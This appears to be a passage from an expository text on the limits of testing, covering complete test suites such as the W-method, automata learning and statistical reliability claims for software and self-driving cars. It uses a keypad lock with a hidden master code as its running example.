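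In topological terms, the claim that the system can produce a given finite trace is an open set. Combining finitely many open sets with "and" gives an open set, but combining infinitely many may not. In an example from Amjad and colleagues, an observer can confirm, for each number i, that an event has happened at least i times. Requiring this for every i gives the claim that the event happens infinitely often, which no observer can confirm or refute.

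Equivalence requires both soundness and precision. An observer can refute it when the system does something the model forbids, but not when the model merely permits too much, unless she knows that the system is deterministic. Equivalence is therefore neither confirmable nor refutable in general. Two runs with the same inputs and different outputs refute the assumption of determinism, but no finite number of runs confirms it.

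A manufacturer who argues from the model that nobody can get in without the code relies on the model being sound, which her tests could refute but cannot confirm. A consultant who finds a break-in route in the model needs only that trace to be possible, not the whole model to be precise, and she can try it on the door.

An observer who already trusts a model of the system can confirm more claims from a finite run. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) describes a system that eventually sends either a harmless signal or an error signal, and then never sends either again. An observer who knows this and sees the harmless signal can conclude that no error will ever occur. But her conclusion relies on the model, so she can't use it as evidence that the model is accurate.

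### Claims that involve chance

Random outcomes rarely rule anything out completely. Suppose that a worn keypad registers a correct entry of 1-2-3 with some unknown probability p. A hundred successes in a row are possible even if p is 0.1, although they would be an astonishing coincidence. Genin and Kelly therefore allow a small chance of error. They call a statistical hypothesis H verifiable if, for every error limit α above zero, there is a method with these two features:

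- If H is false, the chance that the method ever accepts H, at any sample size, is at most α.
- If H is true, the method is certain, with probability 1, to accept H from some sample size onwards.

Under mild technical conditions, they prove that H is verifiable in this sense exactly when it is open in the weak topology. In this topology, two probability distributions are near each other if they give nearly the same probabilities to the events that an experimenter can check. For the keypad, two distributions are near each other when their values of p are. A hypothesis about p is open if, whenever it is true for some value of p, it is also true for all values close enough to that one.

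"p is greater than 0.9" is therefore verifiable, and the proof supplies a method. After n entries, the tester accepts the hypothesis if the share of successes is at least 0.9 + tₙ, where

tₙ = √( ln(π²n² / 6α) / 2n ).

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. It implies that the chance of a false acceptance after n entries is at most 6α/(π²n²). These bounds add up to α over all values of n. With an error limit of 5 per cent, the tester needs about 99.3 per cent successes after 1,000 entries, 93.3 per cent after 10,000 and 91.2 per cent after 100,000. If p is 0.95, she will probably accept the hypothesis within 10,000 entries. If p is only slightly above 0.9, she may need millions, and she can't know beforehand how many.

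The hypothesis that p is exactly 0.5 is refutable but not verifiable. For any fixed number of entries, the chance that a method accepts the hypothesis changes smoothly with p. So a method that is likely to accept it when p is 0.5 is almost as likely to accept it when p is 0.5001, even though the hypothesis is then false.

A tester can refute the claim that a probabilistic model of the lock gives exactly the right probability, but she can never verify it, even if she accepts some chance of error. She can verify that the model's probability is within 0.01 of the true value, if it is. Stating a margin, which an approximate model needs in order to be testable, therefore also makes its accuracy verifiable.

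The theorem assumes that p stays the same and that the outcomes are independent. A keypad can violate both conditions, because its keys wear out and a speck of dirt that spoils one entry may spoil the next. Genin and Kelly mention related results by Daniil Ryabko for some processes whose successive outcomes depend on each other, though those results use a different topology.

The claims a tester can verify also depend on which possibilities she allows for. She cannot verify the claim "the lock never opens after 1, 3" if the probability of an opening could be arbitrarily small. But if she has good reason to believe that the probability is either zero or at least 1 per cent, 1,000 independent failed attempts are strong evidence against a model that permits the opening. A lock with at least a 1 per cent chance of opening would stay shut throughout at most about one in 23,000 such sets of 1,000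 attempts. Similarly, an upper limit on the number of states can allow a finite set of tests to prove that a model of a deterministic lock is exactly right.

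## When can finitely many tests show that a model is exactly right?

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore published *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, a study of what people can learn about a machine by supplying inputs and recording outputs. His machines are deterministic and have finitely many states. He excludes probabilistic machines in the opening passage, which the website Theorem of the Day quotes.

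An experimenter can tell two states of such a machine apart only if some input sequence produces different outputs depending on which state the machine starts in. For the keypad lock, two short sequences distinguish all three states.

| State | Output after 3 | Outputs after 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | closed | closed, closed |
| "1" entered | closed | closed, open |
| "1-2" entered | open | closed, closed |

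A single sequence that gives different outputs from every state, called a distinguishing sequence, would be more convenient, but the lock has none. If the first digit is 3, the states for no progress and "1" entered both output "closed" and become "no progress", so later presses can't reveal which one the lock started in. If the first digit is 2, the same happens to "no progress" and "1-2" entered. With any other first digit, all three states output "closed" and become the same state.

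Suppose a tester resets an unknown lock before each attempt and tries both sequences from a fresh start, after entering 1, and after entering 1-2. If the outputs match the table, the lock has at least three states. Fields (2012) points out in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* that observation can set a lower limit on the number of states in this way, but never an upper limit.

Moore proved that for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, some other machine would have given the same results, although a further experiment would tell the two apart. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) gives a short argument for this. If the longest test has N inputs, a system can behave exactly like the model for N inputs and differently afterwards. Moore's example was a combination lock, which does nothing unusual until somebody enters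 the right combination, and that combination can always be longer than the longest test. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) notes that even the next output of a black box can be a complete surprise.

### What changes with a limit on the number of states

The tester can do better if she knows that the lock isn't too complicated. Suppose that

- the model is a finite table like the lock's, with a response to every input in every state and no two states that behave alike,
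- the system is deterministic, accepts the same inputs, and returns to the same starting state whenever the tester resets it, and
- the system has at most k more states than the model.

Then there is a finite set of tests, called a complete test suite, that the system passes only if it agrees with the model on every input sequence of any length. Passing every test in the suite therefore shows that the model is exactly right.

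Proving that such a suite exists is easy. A table with eight states has 80 entries, one for each state and digit, and each entry is one of 16 combinations of an output and a next state. There are therefore 16⁸⁰ such tables, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶. These tables also cover locks with fewer states, which leave some rows unused. For each table whose outputs differ from the model's on some input sequence, the tester adds one such sequence to the suite, which is finite because there are finitely many tables.

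Far fewer tests are needed. We can group the model's three states and the lock's eight so that states in the same group give the same outputs for every sequence of a given length. If adding one more digit doesn't split any group, longer sequences won't either. Eleven states allow at most ten splits, so if the lock and the model disagree at all, they disagree on some sequence of at most ten digits, and ten billion tests are enough.

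### The W-method

M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently found a much cheaper suite in the 1970s, which testers now call the W-method. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, describe its ingredients:

1. A state cover P is a set of input sequences that leads to every state of the model. It includes the empty sequence. For the lock, P = {empty, 1, 12}.
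2. A characterisation set W is a set of sequences that separates every pair of states in the model. For the lock, W = {3, 23}.
3. The suite is P · I^(≤k+1) · W. Each test starts with a sequence from P, continues with at most k + 1 arbitrary inputs, and ends with a sequence from W.

If the tester knows that the lock has no more than three states, then k = 0. She has three choices for the first part, eleven for the middle (no digit, or one of ten) and two for the last, so the suite has 3 × 11 × 2 = 66 tests. Seven of these are duplicates, and three more are the beginnings of longer tests, so running the longer tests covers them. That leaves 56 tests with 198 key presses in all, few enough to enter by hand in an afternoon.

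Kruger and colleagues outline a two-part proof that these tests are enough. The first part shows that the tests reach every state of the real lock. If the lock passes, it must be in three different states before any digit is pressed, after 1, and after 1-2, so at most k states remain to be found. If pressing one more digit from the states already reached never leads to a new state, there are no others to reach. Allowing one more digit therefore reaches at least one new state until none is left, so k extra digits are enough to reach them all.

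The other part is about what the lock does in those states. Each state s of the real lock can be reached by a sequence from P · I^(≤k). The same sequence leads to a state in the table, and the tests show that the two states respond alike to 3 and to 2-3. No other state in the table responds that way, so we can use this one to label s.

The suite allows k + 1 free digits, rather than k, so that it also covers pressing any digit while the lock is in s. The tests show that the output agrees with the table. They also show that the lock's new state responds to 3 and 2-3 as the table's next state does, so the new state is labeled with that table state. The output and the label are therefore right after one step from any state, and so after any number of steps.

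The argument fails if the limit on the number of states is wrong. Suppose the lock also opens whenever somebody presses 4 and then 5. It then needs a fourth state to record that the last digit was 4. It still passes all 66 tests, because none contains a 4 followed by a 5. With k = 1, the suite has 3 × 111 × 2 = 666 tests and detects the fault.

Bonifacio and Moura (2015), in *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites*, prove that no test suite can be complete if the implementations being tested may have more than a certain number of states. They calculate this number from the size of the suite and the number of states in the model.

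The lock with the master code 907856 has eight states instead of three, so k = 5. The middle part can then have up to six digits, which gives 1,111,111 possibilities, and the suite has 3 × 1,111,111 × 2 = 6,666,666 tests. Before the tester removes duplicates, the suite contains about 56 million key presses, which would take a robot about 21 months at one key a second. The suite for k = 4 is a tenth of the size, but it misses the code because the code ends in 6, and from a fresh start the suite follows each sequence of five digits only with 3 or 2-3.

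A cleverer method could shorten the work, but most of it is unavoidable. A test suite that can detect any possible six-digit master code must contain almost every six-digit sequence somewhere, because any sequence left out could be the master code. The only exceptions are sequences that end in 1-2-3, which open the door anyway.

### Where could the limit come from?

Moore's theorem shows that tests alone can't establish a limit on the number of states, so the tester has to get it from somewhere else. Vaandrager and Melse doubt that she usually can. They see no sensible way to limit a black box to a small number of states, since each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number, so they find the interest in these test suites "somewhat surprising."

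Hardware is one real source of a limit on the number of states, because a chip with b bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ states, whatever program it runs. If an engineer could count the memory cells in the lock, the W-method would require the following.

| Memory in the lock | Most states possible | k | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 4 | 1 | 666 |
| 3 bits | 8 | 5 | 6,666,666 |
| 4 bits | 16 | 13 | about 667 trillion |
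| 8 bits | 256 | 253 | about 7 × 10²⁵⁴ |

The limit is valid in every row but useless from the third row on. Even the cheapest chip has thousands of bits of memory. An engineer who can inspect a circuit closely enough to count its memory cells may also be able to work out what it does, in which case she is no longer testing a black box.

The other assumptions can also fail. The lock that clears its memory after a ten-second pause is not deterministic unless pauses count as inputs. A robot pressing one key a second would never detect the problem. The tester can add "wait ten seconds" as an eleventh input, which increases the suite for k = 5 from 6.7 million to 11.7 million tests. But she has to think of the pause first, and of any other input that might matter, such as two keys pressed at once.

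The tester can't rely on pressing 4 to reset the lock. Pressing 4 returns any lock that follows the table to "no progress", but she doesn't yet know whether this lock follows the table. Taking out the battery is better, but it still fails if the lock stores something in permanent memory, such as a count of wrong entries. Her tests would then start from different states, and the results could depend on the order in which she ran them.

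The lock must also stay the same device afterwards. A complete suite says nothing about a lock whose maker later changes its program.

### Limiting the depth instead of the number

In 1964, F. C. Hennie wrote that test suites of this kind grow very rapidly with the number of extra states, and that further work was needed to make them practical for systems with appreciably more states than the model. The W-method did not solve this problem, because its suites still grow exponentially in k. Vaandrager and Melse claim to have solved it, mainly by changing the tester's assumptions.

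A test suite's fault domain is the class of systems it is meant to cover. Let A be a set of input sequences, usually a state cover of the model. Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on the number of states with a limit on the number of further inputs needed to reach them after a sequence from A. Their fault domain contains every system in which each state is reachable by a sequence from A followed by at most k more inputs. It also contains every system in which two different sequences from A lead to states that behave alike. Such a system is easy to expose because those sequences lead to states that behave differently in the model.

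They prove that the W-method's suites are complete for this much larger class without any additional tests. For the lock with k = 5, the suite covers all locks with up to eight states and some with as many as 311,111. The same 6,666,666 tests would expose a lock with a thousand different six-digit master codes, even though it has far more than eight states, because each state is at most five digits from a fresh start. A lock with one seven-digit code could still pass, although it has only nine states.

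The paper's practical example is a model that other researchers had learned by testing the part of the FreeBSD operating system that handles internet connections. The model has 55 states and 13 inputs. With k = 2, the fault domain contains systems with up to 9,309 states.

Not every complete suite has this advantage. Some later methods leave out tests while still exposing every faulty implementation with up to a given number of states. Vaandrager and Melse give counterexamples for three of them, H, SPY and SPYH. One counterexample uses a turnstile with two inputs, inserting a coin and pushing the bar. SPYH produces five tests for it, which together expose every faulty turnstile with at most three states. Vaandrager and Melse construct a faulty turnstile with five states that passes all five tests but goes wrong after coin, push, coin, push. Each of its states can be reached by a sequence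 in the model's state cover followed by at most one more input, so a W-method suite with k = 1 would have exposed it.

The three methods' guarantees still hold, but a tester who picks the smallest suite for a given number of states may lose protection she didn't know she had, which matters if that number was a guess.

A limit on depth is also an assumption that nobody can check from outside. It is more plausible than a small limit on the number of states, because one programming mistake can easily add many states that are all a step or two away from normal operation. Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often real faults fall within their fault domains. The nearest evidence they cite is an experiment by Felix Hübner and colleagues, who planted bugs in software for an airbag controller and a speed monitor. Test suites from the W-method and a close relative found clearly more of these bugs than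 conventional random testing did, even among bugs outside the class for which the suites were complete. A depth limit is harder to justify for deliberate back doors, because whoever hides one can choose a code longer than the limit.

### Test hypotheses

A tester who has tried only finitely many inputs may want to conclude that a program handles every possible input correctly. To do so, she needs a hypothesis that already covers infinitely many cases. *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (Bougé, 1985) starts from this problem, which Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand had pointed out. The state limit is one example of such a hypothesis.

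Weyuker and Ostrand proposed dividing the inputs into groups and assuming that the program handles either all or none of the inputs in a group correctly. Bougé calls this a uniformity hypothesis. If it holds, one test per group is enough. Marie-Claude Gaudel and colleagues later based a method of testing from formal specifications on such hypotheses. They added the regularity hypothesis, under which a program that is right on all inputs up to a certain size is right on all larger ones too. If the lock has at most eight states and is right on all sequences of ten digits, it is right on all sequences. This is a version of the regularity hypothesis, but the tester doesn't have to assume it separately because it follows from the limit on the states.

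Bougé regards testing as a special kind of proof with two parts. The first is a mathematical proof, like the one for the W-method, that a program that passes the tests is correct if the hypotheses hold. The second is running the tests. Like the guarantee from a verified program, the conclusion holds if its hypotheses do. The tester assumes a limit on how complicated the device can be, instead of making assumptions about compilers and chips.

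Uniformity hypotheses can greatly reduce the number of tests. In the lock's table, the digits 0 and 4 to 9 all have the same effect. If we assume that the real lock also treats them alike, we need to test only one of them, which reduces the ten inputs to four. With k = 5, the suite falls from 6,666,666 tests to 3 × 5,461 × 2 = 32,766. But this hypothesis comes from the table, whose accuracy is what the tests are meant to check. The lock with the master code 907856 treats 9, 0 and 7 differently, so it violates the hypothesis, yet it passes every test.

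Kruger and colleagues reduce the number of tests in a similar way. Their examples include a machine that sells coffee for one euro and espresso for two, and has a tea button that never produces tea. For an early model of this machine, the W-method with k = 2 gives 112 tests. If the tester assumes that the tea and espresso buttons are not needed to reach new states, and leaves them out of the middle part of each test, 12 tests remain. Kruger and colleagues prove that such suites are complete if the assumption is true, but acknowledge that nobody can check it for a black box. Their program therefore combines several reduced suites based on different assumptions, and draws more often on those that have already exposed errors. This helped little with small and medium-sized models, but it allowed them to learn models of large industrial systems that had been out of reach.

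### Systems that can respond in more than one way

The W-method was designed for deterministic machines. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends it to models whose transitions may be nondeterministic or carry numerical weights.

One example is a model that accepts a string of a's and b's if the third letter from the end is an a. A deterministic table for this needs eight states, because its state must record the last three letters. A nondeterministic model needs only four. Whenever it reads an a, it may treat that a as the third letter from the end, and it accepts the string if one of these choices is correct. The new suite for this smaller model has 24 tests. As the distance of the deciding letter from the end increases, the number of states in the deterministic table and the size of its W-method suite grow exponentially, while the new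 suite grows only with the square of the distance.

Only the description is nondeterministic here. A given string is either acceptable or not, so repeating the test always gives the same answer. The lock with the worn keypad is harder, because the tester has to repeat each test and needs a further assumption about how many repetitions are enough. Kocsis and colleagues mention earlier complete suites by Alexandre Petrenko and Nina Yevtushenko for systems of this kind. Kocsis and colleagues consider the problem unfinished for probabilistic systems, because their suites compare exact probabilities, which a tester can only estimate from samples.

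### Learning the model from the tests

In active automata learning, an algorithm builds a model by experimenting on the black box, instead of starting with a model to check. Researchers have used it on security protocols, smart cards, old software and embedded controllers. Most current methods follow Dana Angluin's framework, in which the algorithm uses two kinds of query. An output query runs a sequence of inputs and records the outputs. An equivalence query asks whether the current model is exactly right, and if it isn't, the answer includes a sequence on which the model and the system disagree.

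Running the device answers an output query, but by Moore's theorem, nobody can answer an equivalence query about a black box. Kruger and colleagues explain that people therefore replace the equivalence query with a finite set of tests, either chosen at random, which gives a statistical guarantee, or taken from a suite like the W-method's.

Suppose the algorithm starts by trying each digit on the lock once. The door stays shut, so the simplest model has one state and never opens. A suite with k = 2 tries every three-digit sequence and finds that 1-2-3 opens the door. After some more output queries, the algorithm arrives at the three-state table. If the next suite uses k = 4, the lock with the master code passes it, and the algorithm stops with a wrong model. If the suite uses k = 5, the algorithm finds the code and eventually produces a table with eight states. Then it has to look for a ninth,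 and so on. The tests alone never show that the algorithm can stop.

In a typical mistake, the algorithm might propose a model of the coffee machine that doesn't record a second coin. If somebody inserts two euros and buys a coffee, this model predicts that pressing the coffee button again produces nothing, but the real machine serves another cup. The test that exposes this mistake has the three parts of the W-method. The first coin leads to a known state, the second coin and the first coffee lead to a state that the model gets wrong, and the second coffee reveals the difference.

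In practice, searching for such sequences takes most of the learning time. A learned model that passes a complete suite is exactly right if the system lies in the suite's fault domain. Publishing the k used along with the model lets readers know how large a hidden addition the tests would have found.

### A limit for programs with unlimited memory

All these results require a system with finitely many states. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, has a finite program but an unlimited tape, so it can pass through infinitely many configurations. Even so, finite observation can sometimes determine what such a machine will do forever.

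There are only finitely many Turing machines with five program states and two symbols, so among those that halt when started on a blank tape, there is a longest run. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a computer-checked proof that this run takes 47,176,870 steps, a number known as the fifth Busy Beaver value. A machine of this size that starts on a blank tape and has not halted after that many steps will therefore never halt.

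In this unusual case, a finite run confirms that a program runs forever, because mathematicians had already analyzed every other machine of the same size. Much of their work went into proving that the machines that run past the limit never stop.

No algorithm can calculate such a limit for every number of program states. If one could, it could be used to decide whether any Turing machine halts on a blank tape, by running the machine for that many steps and checking whether it had stopped. No algorithm can decide this for all machines. The same argument shows that no algorithm can calculate a looser limit either.

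## How much does a long record without failures show?

A tester who cannot put an upper bound on the number of states in a lock can still choose inputs at random and estimate how often the lock departs from its model, instead of trying to show that the model is exactly right.

### Three divided by the number of runs

Suppose that in each trial she restarts the keypad lock, enters six random digits, and compares the outputs with the three-state table. The trial fails if any output differs. Let p be the unknown probability that a trial fails. If p stays the same and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.

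This chance shrinks as p grows. It is 5 per cent when

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If the probability p that a trial fails is larger than 3/n, then n trials will all succeed less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians therefore say that n trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that p is at most 3/n. For example, after 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most one in a thousand.

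For the lock with the master code 907856, p is one in a million, so she needs about 3.0 million trials for a 95 per cent chance of entering the code. A robot that presses one key a second would take about seven months to run them. Unlike the complete test suites, this calculation needs no limit on the number of states, but it can never rule out a failure that is rare enough.

People often claim more than a long record without failures supports. Suppose a car has driven a million miles without an accident, and its maker claims a rate of less than one accident per million miles. A car that averaged one accident per million miles would still have about a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without one. The record therefore supports the maker's claim with only 63 per cent confidence, and the maker would need three million accident-free miles to reach 95 per cent.

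### Records that nobody can collect

In 2013, road accidents in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

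That is the best case, in which nobody dies. If there are deaths, the 95 per cent margin of error on the estimated rate is about 1.96/√x times the estimate, where x is the number of deaths. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent therefore takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet matches human drivers on that measure.

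Aircraft software has to meet stricter targets. By the 3/n rule, showing that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered an even stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours on average. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for one failure.

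Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, a program's probability of failing on an input was 0.98 after one bug fix and 0.00077 after six. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these results. A flight controller that receives ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, and the line drops below that after 23 fixes. But testers can fix a bug only after it appears, and they would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd.

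The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program, which then vote on each output. The system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, the system fails about three times in a trillion. Engineers can therefore measure the failure rate of each version and calculate the system's rate from it.

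The weak point is the assumption of independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Those programs failed often enough for joint failures to show up, but the experiment would take too long with more reliable programs. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing will probably reveal no joint failure. An assessor who concludes from this that the versions are independent will calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

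Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can show that a model of joint failures is inaccurate, but can never show that it is accurate for ultrareliable software, which they define as software with fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour.

Their formula allows an exception for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a month and testers can try an input every tenth of a second, the same target takes about 16 days of testing. Some emergency systems are closer to this, but flight controllers are nothing like it. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are fairly modest.

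### What the assessor believed beforehand

Having 95 per cent confidence in a lock does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that it is reliable. Suppose a factory makes only bad locks, with p slightly above 3/n. Nearly one in twenty will pass all n trials, and every lock that passes is bad. To calculate the probability that a particular lock is reliable, the tester also needs a prior, the probability she gave each possibility before the trials.

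Suppose she gives a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that the system never fails, and 0.5 to the hypothesis that it fails with some known probability p in each run. After n clean runs, Bayes' rule gives

P(never fails) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − p)ⁿ).

| Clean runs | If the alternative is p = 10⁻⁴ | If the alternative is p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.99995 | 0.52 |
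| 1,000,000 | almost 1 | 0.73 |

Ten thousand runs without a failure are decent evidence against a failure rate of one in 10,000, because a system with that rate would probably have failed by then, but they are almost no evidence against a rate of one in a million, because a system with that rate would almost certainly have produced the same record. The tester who suspects a six-digit master code faces the one-in-a-million case.

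In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that some systems need such high reliability that failure-free testing alone could never give enough confidence in it. A short calculation shows why. Suppose an assessor knows nothing about a system's hourly failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will survive another t hours is

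t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. To put the chance of failure in the next hour at one in a billion, an assessor needs about a billion hours without failure. If she wants to claim this after only a few thousand hours, nearly all her confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a proof or experience with similar systems.

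### Assuming the worst about the prior

Ordinary Bayesian inference requires an assessor to choose a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When the record contains few or no failures, her conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and she may have chosen it because it makes the mathematics easy. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) instead use conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor states only what she can defend, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that this car's rate of fatal accidents is below the design target". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method finds the one that leaves her with the least confidence after the observations.

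For a clean record, one can find this worst prior by hand. Let ε be the design target, θ the assessor's confidence that the car meets it, and b the weaker bound that she wants to claim. Among cars that meet the target, a clean record is least likely for a car with a rate of exactly ε, so the worst prior puts all of θ there. The remaining probability does the most damage just above b, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as a false claim allows. After n clean miles, her confidence in the claim is at least

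θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues set b at the human fatality rate and ε at a hundredth of it. The formula then gives these distances for 95 per cent confidence.

| Confidence before any driving | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 10 per cent | 476 million |

An assessor who starts out undecided needs almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The one who starts at 90 per cent needs only a quarter of that, but those miles raise her odds only from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. Her conclusion therefore depends mostly on where the 90 per cent came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from simple backup systems that bring the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

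This approach requires far more driving when failures occur. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a classical test needs about five billion miles. If 43 people die during the test, roughly the number expected at that rate, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles, even with the same 90 per cent prior. With this prior, no amount of driving supports a claim that the car is better than its design target, because the assessor gave no reason to believe that.

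A feasible amount of testing can support less demanding claims. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, mention vehicles that inspect offshore rigs. Given 90 per cent prior confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 miles, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough to claim that the rate is below one in 1,000.

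A conservative calculation can still be too optimistic if the record lacks detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. As long as the monitor never fails, it doesn't matter whether the log would have recorded the type of failure.

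After the first failure, taking its type into account can greatly change how much more evidence an assessor needs. Suppose the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, and the assessor wants to know how many more correct decisions would restore her confidence. If she takes the type of failure into account, and assumes that neither of the two types can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵, she needs about ten trillion. If she knows only that some failure occurred, she calculates a number about a thousand times smaller.

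Without a minimum for each type of failure, the answer is infinite. The assessor's prior then allows a worst case in which no monitor good enough to meet the claim ever intervenes needlessly. In that case, one needless intervention proves that this monitor doesn't meet the claim. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor with incomplete logs calculate her confidence for every combination of failure types that could have occurred and use the lowest result.

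### Models chosen to fit the record

All these calculations test a claim made before the record was collected. If a consultant watches the lock and then draws a table to fit what she saw, she can't use the 3/n bound, because a different record would have led her to a different table. If she considers enough wrong tables, one of them may fit the record by luck.

Learning theory provides a bound that allows for this choice. It belongs to a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, now known as probably approximately correct learning. Let H be the finite class of models that the consultant considers, and |H| the number of models in it. Take a model in H that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that it fits m independent random samples is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such models, so the chance that any of them fits all the samples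 is at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many samples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every model in H fitting all of them is wrong on at most a fraction ε of cases. The "probably" in the name refers to δ, and the "approximately" refers to ε.

Suppose it takes 100 bits to specify a model, so that |H| = 2¹⁰⁰. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the consultant needs about 7,231 samples. If H contained just one model, she would need 300, the same number the 3/n bound gives. She needs the other 6,931 because she chooses the model after seeing the data.

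There are 16⁸⁰, or 2³²⁰, possible eight-state tables for the lock. If the consultant finds one that fits about 22,500 random six-digit trials, she can be 95 per cent confident that it is wrong on at most 1 per cent of such trials. This holds however many states the real lock has, because the limit of eight applies only to the tables she considers. If no table fits, the lock is more complicated than any of them.

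The guarantee is weak where it matters for security. The original three-state table would probably pass too, because random trials rarely hit the master code. The consultant needs about 225 million random trials to reduce ε to one in a million, more than thirty times as many tests as in the complete suite for locks with up to eight states.

### Failures that come in bursts

All these formulas multiply probabilities, which assumes that runs are independent, but real failures often cluster. A fault can corrupt a program's memory and make later runs fail. An aircraft can fly into rough weather that keeps producing difficult inputs.

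Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a simple model of clustering. Let x be the probability that any given run fails, and λ the probability that a failure follows another failure. The chance of n clean runs is then

(1 − x)(1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose that dirt in the keypad spoils one entry in a thousand on average, but in bursts of about 100 entries, so that x = 0.001 and λ = 0.99. The chance of 3,000 clean entries is 97 per cent. If the failures were independent, it would be 5 per cent. A tester who assumes independence will treat the clean record as strong evidence that the keypad spoils fewer than one entry in a thousand, although a clean record was very likely even at that rate.

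The assessor usually doesn't know λ, so Salako and Zhao let her give some probability to clustering and look again for the worst prior. In one example, she is 75 per cent sure that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and wants to claim that it fails on at most one in 10,000. As failure-free runs accumulate, her confidence in that claim first rises and then falls, eventually towards zero.

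Even a system that fails once in 100,000 demands will almost certainly fail at some point in a long enough series of independent tests. If it never does, the more likely explanation is a flaw in the testing. The tests may all be easy, or the procedure that checks the answers may be missing failures. An unreliable system could then also produce a perfect record.

The decline disappears if the assessor thinks the software may contain no faults, as she might for a simple reactor protection system, because a faultless system would also produce an endless clean record. Her confidence then levels off at a limit that further testing can't raise. If she starts with 70 per cent confidence that there are no faults, and gives 10 per cent to clustering, the limit is about 87.5 per cent.

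A few isolated failures can lead to more confidence than none. They show that the tests can reveal failures and that the failures don't come in long bursts, so the successes around them are stronger evidence. In some cases that Salako and Zhao study, confidence approaches certainty as successful runs accumulate if the record includes a few such failures, but falls if it includes none. Each additional failure still makes the required record longer.

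### Records from an earlier version

Makers of self-driving cars update the software during testing, so the miles driven before an update are evidence about an older version. Zhao and colleagues work out how much of that evidence an assessor can apply to the new version, starting from the 69 million failure-free miles that gave her 95 per cent confidence in the old one.

If she is certain that the new version is at least as safe, all the old miles count and she needs no new ones. If she is 99 per cent sure, she needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80 per cent, she needs about 170 million more, well over twice as many as she needed for the old version. She had a 90 per cent prior that the old version met its design target, but for the new one she has only the weaker belief that it is no worse than the old. The same calculation applies to a car that moves to another city.

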